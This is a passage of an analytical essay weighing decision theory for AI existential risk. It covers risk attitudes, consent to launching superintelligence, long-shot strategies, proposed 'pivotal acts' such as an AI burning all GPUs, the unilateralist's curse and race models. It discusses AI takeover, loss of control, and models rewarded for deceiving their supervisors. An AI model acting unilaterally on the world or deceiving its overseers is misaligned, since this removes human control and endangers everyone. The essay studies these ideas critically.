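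The argument depends on the miserable future. Without it, extinction would be the worst outcome, and since r(P) always rises with P, even the most cautious person would prefer a higher chance of survival. The two-outcome result therefore also holds in Buchak's theory. Caution can count in favour of extinction only if some possible futures are worse than extinction, as MacAskill and Assadi's infernotopia would be.

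The conclusion also depends on the numbers. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the happy future more than about two and a half times as good, a person this cautious would prefer to prevent extinction. She might also prefer to prevent it if the money spent on doing so made a good future more likely, given that humanity survives. In the published version, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to people who prioritize the long-term future, not as a reason to hasten extinction.

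Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that a person who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a good future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, however cautious the person is. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as building terrible weapons or rushing towards advanced AI, could also leave survivors in the kind of miserable future that person fears.

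This is a convincing answer to the case for hastening extinction, but terrible futures still matter to the decision about launching AI. In the break-even formula, they are outcomes with negative value. If success is worth 100 and the miserable future −100, each percentage point of probability for misery lowers the break-even risk of extinction by two points. With a fallback of 50, a 5 percent chance of misery lowers the break-even risk from 50 to 40 percent for a risk-neutral person, and further for a cautious one.

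### Who may accept the risk for everyone else?

All these calculations show what a single decision-maker should do, but a launch would put everyone at risk. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk and whose preferences would override everyone else's.

People who agree on all the facts may still have very different break-even risks. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American has a utility of 3 and should accept a risk of up to 57 percent in return for unlimited consumption. Someone who consumes ten times the average has a utility of 6.9 and should accept only 1.4 percent. As Jones observes, poor people have more to gain from such a gamble than rich people. No single figure would suit everyone, and the average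 could be far too high for millions of people.

Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together on a dangerous mountain. The leader has to choose between going on and turning back, and has no time to consult the others. If she falls, everyone will be badly hurt. She knows that five of them would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that when a decision could seriously harm people, the more cautious among them should have extra weight. Buchak goes further and recommends that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew considers this too strict, because it is surely acceptable for a government to build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people think them too dangerous.

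Either rule is hard to extend to future generations. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at the gamble from each person's point of view. But a person who will be born only if the launch succeeds doesn't face that gamble, because she never exists if there is a catastrophe. The choice may also affect what future people are like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe someone who can have a child now, with an uncertain future, or a different child later, with a secure one. The first child would grow up to be cautious and the second to love risk. Whichever child is born would have preferred the other choice, so a rule that tells parents to follow their child's attitude to risk would condemn both options.

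Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler reason for the hikers to turn back, which is that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They don't insist that this duty exists, but it explains common judgements about other cases. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who agrees to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient usually is. Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but in that case the surgeon would be operating on eight billion people, most of whom would not have agreed.

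A strict rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid a launch even if the risk were tiny and the benefits enormous, because nobody could get that consent. Supporters of a launch can add that people dying of diseases AI might cure haven't agreed to wait. The strength of this reply depends on whether killing people is worse than failing to save them. The break-even formula treats the two alike because it counts only outcomes. Most people think killing is worse, so they can accept every number in the calculation and still deny that a company may act on it.

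Consent could also be indirect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that elected representatives may have a reason to follow other people's attitudes to risk, though private individuals usually don't. That gives an elected government a better claim than a company to make the decision. But no government represents the citizens of other countries, who would face the same risk.

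## When do long shots become rational?

Someone who thinks humanity is likely to lose control of AI may choose a plan that will probably fail over a safer plan that will almost certainly fail. The first plan is a high-variance bet, meaning that its possible results range from much worse to much better than the safer plan's. Such a bet can be worth taking even if its average result is worse, as long as only results above some threshold count and the safer plan will probably fall short.

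### Above and below the threshold

A small bird in winter has to find enough food by dusk to survive the night. If its usual feeding ground will provide slightly more than it needs, it should stay there. If the usual ground will leave it slightly short, it should try a less predictable one, even if it would find less food there on average, because a bird that falls slightly short dies just as surely as one that finds nothing. As de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle explain in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025), the same reasoning may apply to people who are struggling to meet their basic needs.

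A bell curve shows how much difference the spread can make. Let μ be the expected result, σ its standard deviation and T the threshold. The chance of success is

Φ((μ − T)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Expected result | Chance of success if σ = 0.5 | Chance of success if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 2% | 31% |
| One unit above the threshold | 98% | 69% |

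A wider spread moves both figures towards 50 percent but never past it. Someone facing near-certain failure can therefore improve their odds by adding variance, but they can't make success likely that way. The added variance can still be worth a large drop in the expected result. With a standard deviation of 2, the expected result could fall to four units below the threshold before the chance of success dropped back to 2 percent.

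On the all-or-nothing view, humanity will have a superb future if its work on AI safety is good enough, and no future otherwise. In the bell-curve model, whether this view favours long shots depends on the believer's p(doom). Someone whose p(doom) is 90 percent should want more variance, while someone whose p(doom) is 10 percent should want less. At 50 percent, which is Irving's estimate, variance makes no difference.

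There is modest evidence that people follow this logic. De Courson and colleagues asked 472 British and French adults to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum of between €100 and €700. Someone €400 short of the rent should take a sure €400, but someone €600 short should prefer the gamble to the same €400. The people who felt most secure and those who felt least secure took more risks than those in between. However, the pattern did not appear when the researchers measured security by comparing people's incomes with their bills, and the gambles were hypothetical.

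### Bold and timid gamblers

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who keeps betting until she reaches a target or goes broke. In Shepp's (2009) version, the gambler owes money to the mafia, who will kill her unless she repays all of it. Under bold play, she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Under timid play, she stakes one unit at a time.

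Suppose she has 25 units, needs 100, and wins each even-money bet with probability p. Bold play succeeds if she wins twice in a row, going from 25 to 50 to 100, so its chance of success is p². For timid play, Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the formula

[(q/p)²⁵ − 1] / [(q/p)¹⁰⁰ − 1],

where q = 1 − p is the chance of losing a bet.

| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play succeeds | Timid play succeeds |
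|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | about 3 times in 10 million |
| 55% | 30% | 99% |

With a 45 percent chance of winning each bet, the gambler loses on average a tenth of everything she stakes. Bold play puts fewer than 50 units at risk on average, while timid play lasts about 250 bets, long enough for the casino to take nearly everything. With a 55 percent chance, she has the advantage and should make as many small bets as she can.

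She is equally far behind in both cases, so being far behind is not enough to justify boldness. It also matters whether her position is improving or worsening over time. Similarly, a low chance of surviving AI doesn't justify a desperate plan if ordinary work on alignment and regulation improves that chance each year. The case for such a plan is stronger if the chance is falling.

Even in a bad casino, the gambler doesn't have to stake as much as possible every time. With 60 units, she would stake 40 under bold play, but Siegrist shows that she does equally well by staking 10 and trying to reach 100 without dropping below 50. She has to stake everything only if she drops to 50. If her debt grows every time she bets, bold play is not always the best strategy, according to *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*.

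All this assumes that money short of the target is worthless. If the gambler can keep whatever she has, bold play with a 45 percent chance of winning each bet leaves her with an average of 0.2025 × 100 = 20.25 units, so she would do better to keep her 25. But this conclusion depends on how much the target matters. If reaching 100 brought an extra benefit worth 24 units, bold play would be worth 0.2025 × 124, or about 25.1, slightly more than not playing. A person who values middling outcomes can therefore still have reason to take a long shot if the best outcome is sufficiently better.

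### Dignity and outs

In April 2022, Yudkowsky declared in his essay "Death with Dignity" that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment and should at least try to fail with more dignity. He posted it on April Fool's Day, but Ladish writes in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he has heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days.

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. In a passage that Ladish quotes, he writes that the odds are so bad that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". But on the log-odds scale, every doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50 to 67 percent.

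This may help people stay motivated, but it is a poor guide to where effort does the most good, because the second improvement adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky seems to have followed ordinary probabilities in his own life. He says he worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50 percent, and that he now works a little less hard.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be a serious mistake for people facing such odds to treat every long shot as worth trying, even though the threshold model might seem to justify it. He imagines someone with a clever scheme who reasons that if it can't work, everyone will die anyway, so they should act as if it will. He replies that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, is preparing for a world that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

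Yudkowsky also expects surprises to make a difficult task harder. An engineer who misunderstands rocketry usually gets an early explosion, not a rocket that works the first time on half the fuel. Similarly, a desperate scheme may widen the bell curve but lower the expected result so far that success becomes less likely. Yudkowsky says that in a field like alignment, a plan that seems to have a 40 percent chance of working has none. He offers no evidence for this figure, and the same discount would rule out many cautious plans too. But his practical advice doesn't depend on it. He wants people to keep working on the problem as they believe it to be, so that they can take advantage if part of it turns out to be easier than expected.

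Ladish agrees with this strategy but finds the talk of dying demotivating. He prefers a term from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. She should play as if she will draw one, since losing narrowly is no better than losing badly. If she has no outs, she should look for some, but Ladish warns against pretending that the nearest plan is an out.

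He also distinguishes assuming something because it is comfortable from assuming it because survival requires it. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right. If it needs four, and each has a 30 percent chance, the plan has less than a 1 percent chance of working, but it can still make sense for someone to work on one of the four.

A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a similar list of the ways humanity might survive AI. One possibility is simply that the situation is better than it looks, and then a long shot could do great damage. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that the situation is desperate, in which case ordinary safety work has a 1 percent chance of success and a long shot has 3 percent. If you are wrong, ordinary work has a 70 percent chance, and the long shot, which disrupts that work, has 40 percent. The overall chances are

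ordinary work: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 70% = 7.9%

long shot: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%.

Ordinary work is the better choice, even though the long shot would triple the chance of success in the situation you think you are in. Your p(doom) is over 90 percent either way. A high p(doom) does not by itself justify a long shot, because much of the remaining chance of success may come from worlds where the pessimism is mistaken.

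Yudkowsky is still very pessimistic, but he now argues mainly for the treaty proposed in his book with Soares, as he did in his 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. MIRI now also prioritises policy and public communication over research. A reply in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* explains that the organisation plans to try things unlike anything it has tried before, so its record does little to help outsiders judge them. This strategy is also high-variance, but it is public, so other people can examine and reject it.

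### A single decisive act

Some people who expect governments to fail hope instead for a "pivotal act". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, defines this as "a single, large world-changing act" that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. Yudkowsky's example is using an AI to burn all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He reasons that even if one developer builds a safe AI, a less careful developer could destroy the world six months later. He argues that an AI weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to prevent that.

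In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that AI could cause extinction and that some other project would probably build an unsafe one eventually. He denies that the first developer should therefore attack everyone else's hardware. Before a company can build an AI powerful enough to do that, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

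Critch also argues that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The company would need staff who were willing to sabotage other businesses, and it would struggle to keep their trust or its partners'. Rivals who heard about the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would hurry and take more risks. If the company built a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could intervene. It could then give an AI with hidden goals permission to attack the world's computers.

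He thinks humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, perhaps with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but that AI developers should not do this themselves. He proposes replacing the pivotal act with a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each introduce part of the change.

Yudkowsky replies in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vaguer. He asks who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He says he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how drastic any sufficient measure would be. That is a fair challenge to Critch's example, a network of pulse emitters that would shut down rogue AI anywhere, but it doesn't address the objection that a company planning such a measure in secret would make its rivals more dangerous.

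Much of the disagreement is about whether governments will listen. One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* points out that people who favour pivotal acts generally think governments won't, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade humanity to do it. Yudkowsky's later appeals to governments suggest he now thinks persuading them is worth a serious attempt.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Let *s* be the chance that a desperate scheme saves the world, *b* the chance that everyone else's efforts would do so without it, and *b′* the chance that they still would if the scheme were tried and failed. The scheme raises the chance of survival only if

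s + (1 − s)b′ > b.

Suppose the scheme has a 3 percent chance of working but reduces the others' chance from 10 to 6 percent. The overall chance of survival then falls from 10 to about 8.8 percent. If the others had only a 1 percent chance to begin with, and the scheme reduced it to 0.6 percent, the overall chance would rise from 1 to about 3.6 percent. The scheme is equally likely to work in both cases, but it is justified in the second because the others' chance was so low to begin with.

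Yudkowsky uses a similar argument against lying. People who deceived the public to gain money or influence might have more resources when a real chance appeared, but others would then need to believe them, and would have good reason not to.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more hopeful in *Success without dignity* (2023). He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. In his view, most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from up close, so a badly flawed effort may still succeed.

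Karnofsky's hope depends on AI systems at roughly human level. These may be fairly easy to align, and companies have commercial reasons to try, such as avoiding lawsuits. They could train AI "watchdogs" to look for dangers in other systems, and search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves. If this worked, safe systems could greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The safe systems could then help align more advanced AI, find and fix security flaws, or demonstrate the danger in a way that convinced governments to act.

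He considers three main objections. AI might race past human level before anyone has safe systems to help, even human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions with it, and a few misaligned systems might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50 percent likely, but together they could still make failure more likely than not. If each had a 40 percent chance, independently of the others, and any one of them would ruin the plan, the plan would survive only 22 percent of the time.

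One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has also weakened. In 2023 the most capable models had been trained with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can also reward it for deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that developers would use more of it, and they have.

Karnofsky disagrees with "Death with Dignity" mainly about strategy. If humanity needs a miracle, the only useful work may be buying time and supporting brilliant people who might produce one. Karnofsky thinks every bit of alignment research, security and monitoring improves the odds, as do good communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that some people prefer the view that we need a miracle because they enjoy intellectual work and dislike public relations.

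If the outcome is already very uncertain, a bell-curve model favors steady improvements over gambles. Suppose humanity survives if the result is above a threshold, and the expected result is one unit below it, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of survival is then 31 percent. Raising the expected result by half a unit increases the chance to 40 percent, and so does doubling the standard deviation to 4. But if the expected result is one unit above the threshold, the half-unit improvement increases the chance from 69 to 77 percent, while doubling the standard deviation reduces it to 60 percent. Steady improvements help in both cases, so people who don't know which side of the threshold humanity is on should usually prefer them to gambles.

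If σ were 0.5 and humanity were three units below the threshold, the half-unit improvement would barely raise the chance of crossing it. Karnofsky's strategy therefore depends on his claim that the future "could really go lots of different ways". Much the same uncertainty that gives him hope also reduces the benefit of adding more variance.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show how well-meaning people who act independently can do harmful things too often. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and only one had to think it was a good idea. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

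In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is V and the errors have the cumulative distribution F, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the action's true value, V, is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

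Desperate schemes are especially vulnerable, because the person who acts may be too hopeful about the scheme or too pessimistic about everyone else's efforts. If people make independent errors of the same size in both judgments, the chance that at least one of the four people will act rises to about two thirds.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, vote or defer to an existing institution. In 1974 a large group of American biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers, and they resumed under shared guidelines after a conference the following year. Someone who can't consult the others can set a higher bar for acting. If four people could act, and actions of this kind are as likely to be good as bad, each should go ahead only if the action seems about one standard deviation better than doing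 nothing.

The curse can also prevent good actions. If a treaty needs every country's agreement, the most doubtful government can block it, even if the others are right to support it. Requiring unanimous consent before anyone acts therefore replaces one version of the problem with another.

The record of people who defied the majority is weak evidence about gambles that could kill everyone, because humanity survived all the failures in it. Such defiance may still have done more good than harm overall. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the overall effect may have been good, and *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument against their principle of conformity.

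### What a failed long shot destroys

A long shot can also throw away a middling future that a safer plan would have secured. Suppose a cautious policy has a 2 percent chance of leading to a superb future worth 100, a 60 percent chance of leading to a middling one worth *m*, and a 38 percent chance of leading to ruin. A long shot has a 10 percent chance of the superb future and otherwise leads to ruin. If middling futures are worth nothing, the long shot is five times as good. But the cautious policy is better if

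2 + 0.6m > 10,

which is true whenever *m* is above about 13.

Someone who accepts Dichotomy can't simply set *m* to zero, because a middling world might still lead to a superb one later. If it did so more than about 13 percent of the time, the cautious policy would also offer the better chance of a superb future.

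## Does an all-or-nothing prize justify racing?

A developer who would not otherwise gamble on superintelligence may do so because a rival seems about to. The reasoning is that somebody will build it and whoever does so first will win everything, so the most careful or best-intentioned competitor should make sure to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in 2024, warning that the free world's survival would be at stake. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who wrote in 2026, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

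*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four premises in the case for a national race, but rejects its conclusion. The premises are that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. Some supporters also think racing would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of that lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment.

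### When a rival's gamble becomes the fallback

The argument for racing raises the break-even risk because it assumes that a rival will launch if you don't. Suppose success is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and the rival would launch with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the rival's success would be as good as yours, declining to launch is worth 70, so launching is better at any risk below 30 percent. You might refuse even a 10 percent risk if declining meant keeping the world as it is. If the rival's success would be worth half as much to you as your own, declining is worth 35 and the break-even risk rises to 65 percent. If it would be worth nothing, launching is better however small your chance of success.

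These figures assume that the rival is certain to launch. Suppose there is only an even chance that it will, and otherwise everyone waits for a launch with a 10 percent risk. If the rival's success would be as good as yours, the break-even risk falls from 30 to 20 percent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which the rival is unlikely to build superintelligence. The United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, and the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, exposing all of humanity to the 10 percent risk. If it thought a Chinese success 80 percent as good as its own, and China also had a 10 percent risk of losing control, the expected loss from holding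 back would be only 5.6 percent of the value at stake, compared with 10 percent from going ahead, so it should hold back.

Many people think extinction would be worse than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

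The argument also depends on developers judging one another accurately. Suppose two companies would each launch with a 25 percent risk, but each estimates its own risk at 20 percent and the other's at 30 percent. Each will hurry to beat a rival it wrongly believes is less careful. This won't make the world safer, and hurrying may increase the risk that each was trying to reduce.

### Racing to the Precipice

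*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of *n* teams has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

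Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, while losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se* more than a rival's win would have been. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

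s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case where μ is 2, which means differences in ability can be up to twice as large as the advantage a team gets by dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any abilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
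|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information generally makes these races more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. When all abilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead chooses complete safety. But when ability matters little and enmity is low, making every team's ability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and his co-authors also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

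Whether an all-or-nothing belief leads to racing depends on the enmity parameter, *e*. Someone who thinks humanity will either die out or reach a near-best future, whoever builds the AI, has an *e* close to 0. She has a reason to overtake a rival only if the rival is more likely than she is to kill everyone. If she instead thinks a rival who wins will take everything and use it badly, her *e* is close to 1, and she will give up a great deal of safety to win.

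### A race between two developers

A simpler game shows how much depends on the value of second place. Two developers each choose to be careful, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, or to rush, with a 20 percent risk. If only one rushes, it always wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Your own success is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, so the choices have these expected values for you:

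| Choices | Rival's success worth 0 | Rival's success worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| Only you rush | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0 | 0.64 |
| Both rush | 0.40 | 0.72 |

If a rival's success is worth nothing to you, rushing is better whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so you are in a prisoner's dilemma. You both rush and get 0.40 each, although you would each have got 0.475 if both had been careful.

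If a rival's success is worth 80 percent of your own, you should be careful when the rival is careful, because being careful has an expected value of 0.855 and rushing has 0.80. If the rival rushes, you should still rush. Your choice therefore depends on trust, and you should be careful only if you are at least 59 percent confident that the rival will be. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a problem of trust when second place is worth about 68 percent of first.

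The more dangerous rushing is, the less a competitor needs to trust its rival before choosing to be careful. If rushing carried a 50 percent risk and second place were worth 80 percent of first, 12 percent confidence that the rival would be careful would be enough. But a competitor who thinks second place is worthless should rush against a careful rival unless the risk of rushing exceeds 52.5 percent.

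Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, c the cost that both countries bear if either rushes, and x the chance that a careful country beats one that rushes. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.1, both countries will rush unless the shared cost is above 32. If B is 80 instead, a shared cost of 8 is enough to make mutual caution stable.

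Countries that compete for years can also punish each other for rushing. Abraham and colleagues find that the threat of punishment helps sustain cooperation when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings greater benefits in the meantime. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later chance to carry it out.

### If both sides could stop

In these games somebody always builds the AI. The author of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a pause in which nobody does. Let W be how much better winning is than a mutual pause, and D how much worse ruin is. A developer whose rival has paused should pause too if the risk of ruin is above

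W/(W + D).

If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. It doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a developer whose rival has paused can't lose the race. The fear of losing still matters, because it raises how confident each developer must be that its rival will pause. With the same ratio and a 20 percent risk of ruin, a developer needs to be 44 percent confident if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 71 percent confident if losing is five times as bad.

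The threshold is the level of risk at which racing and pausing are equally good, so it also depends on what would happen after a pause. Two people who both expect the future to be either superb or worthless can therefore disagree completely about pausing if only one of them thinks it would make a superb future more likely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, in which a state that pauses still has some chance of winning. If two rivals are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly well what it takes to win, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, that threshold falls to 0.8. Once catastrophe is about nine times as bad, a state should pause even if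 its rival races. These results are somewhat too favourable to pausing, because the model treats any superintelligence built by a state that paused as perfectly safe.

The same model points to a problem with Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead. A state that is far ahead may slow down for safety, but its rival may then take more risks because it sees its only chance to overtake.

### The Manhattan Trap

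Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that race advocates make, and argue that they count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states know this and act rationally to survive. A state that races then faces three dangers in turn:

- **War.** A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project's data centres before it was finished. If the rival could steal the technology instead, the leader would lose its advantage.
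- **Loss of control.** An AI could overpower every rival only if its abilities grew very quickly, which is also when developers would have least time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the AI could also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a problem of trust. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that the other will. Even imperfect inspections could give them that much confidence, and a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide.

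A "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or tyranny is not enough to make a state prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the dangers must outweigh the advantage of coming first. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that the dangers grow with the size of the prize, but they don't show that the dangers grow faster than the prize.

The risk of war may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman reply that if rivals haven't grasped the importance of superintelligence, there is no need to race them. But a state might want to build it before its rivals realise how important it is. Inspections could also become less useful, since better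 algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence with ordinary hardware.

Race advocates can still argue that a particular rival will never hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because racing encourages the other side to race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is racing to superintelligence. But Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A nervous rival could easily mistake this company's plan for a national strategy.

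### Three doctrines

Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about what AI will do. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) divides expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement. Believers in dominance expect the first developer of superintelligence to control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in extinction expect AI to become just as powerful but think humanity will lose control of it. Believers in replacement expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the system of separate states.

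Belief in dominance makes racing seem necessary, because even a small lead could decide everything. Believers who also distrust their rival are in the version of the game where second place is worthless and the risk of rushing seems bearable. For believers in replacement, coming second means losing some sales and influence, which justifies competing but not risking a catastrophe. Believers in extinction expect the AI itself to win. If rushing carries a 90 percent risk, the expected value of rushing alone is only 0.10, much worse than the 0.475 from mutual caution.

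Many people think both dominance and extinction are plausible. Someone who gives them equal weight might put the risk of rushing at 20 percent if dominance is the right view and 90 percent if extinction is, which averages 55 percent. Rushing against a careful rival stops being worthwhile at 52.5 percent, even if second place is worthless, so this person should narrowly decide against it. But this assumes that careful development would reduce the risk to 5 percent. Many believers in extinction doubt that it would, which is why they want nobody to build superintelligence.

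Amadori and colleagues also warn that countries guided by different doctrines could misread each other. A government that believes in the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, while the rival, expecting only economic competition, would see them as an unprovoked attack.

### Is second place worthless?

Followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders so far. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. It also finds that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a downloadable model that came third on a leading independent index (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

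Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) gives the American lead in March as 2.7 percent. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of the average delay, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close. All these comparisons may understate the American lead, because companies can withhold their strongest models. Anthropic, for example, had not released Claude Mythos when it revealed the model's hacking abilities in April.

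A lead of a few months has not given anyone a decisive advantage, but it might if AI took over AI research. If progress became three to five times faster, as MacAskill expects, a seven-month lead would be worth about two to three years of progress at today's pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even that might not be decisive. Followers can steal a model or train their own on its outputs, the leader would still need time to manufacture weapons, and rivals could sabotage its data centres. Very fast progress would also make it more likely that no human controlled the winning AI. These are reasons to doubt that second place would be worthless, but nobody has seen a race in which AI does most of the research.

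Close competition has mixed effects on safety. It weakens the case for racing by making total victory less likely. But if developers still believe total victory is possible, close competition makes them more reckless, because sacrificing a little safety could decide who wins. It also leaves the leader only a few months to spend on alignment, which is much less reassuring than the healthy lead Aschenbrenner describes.

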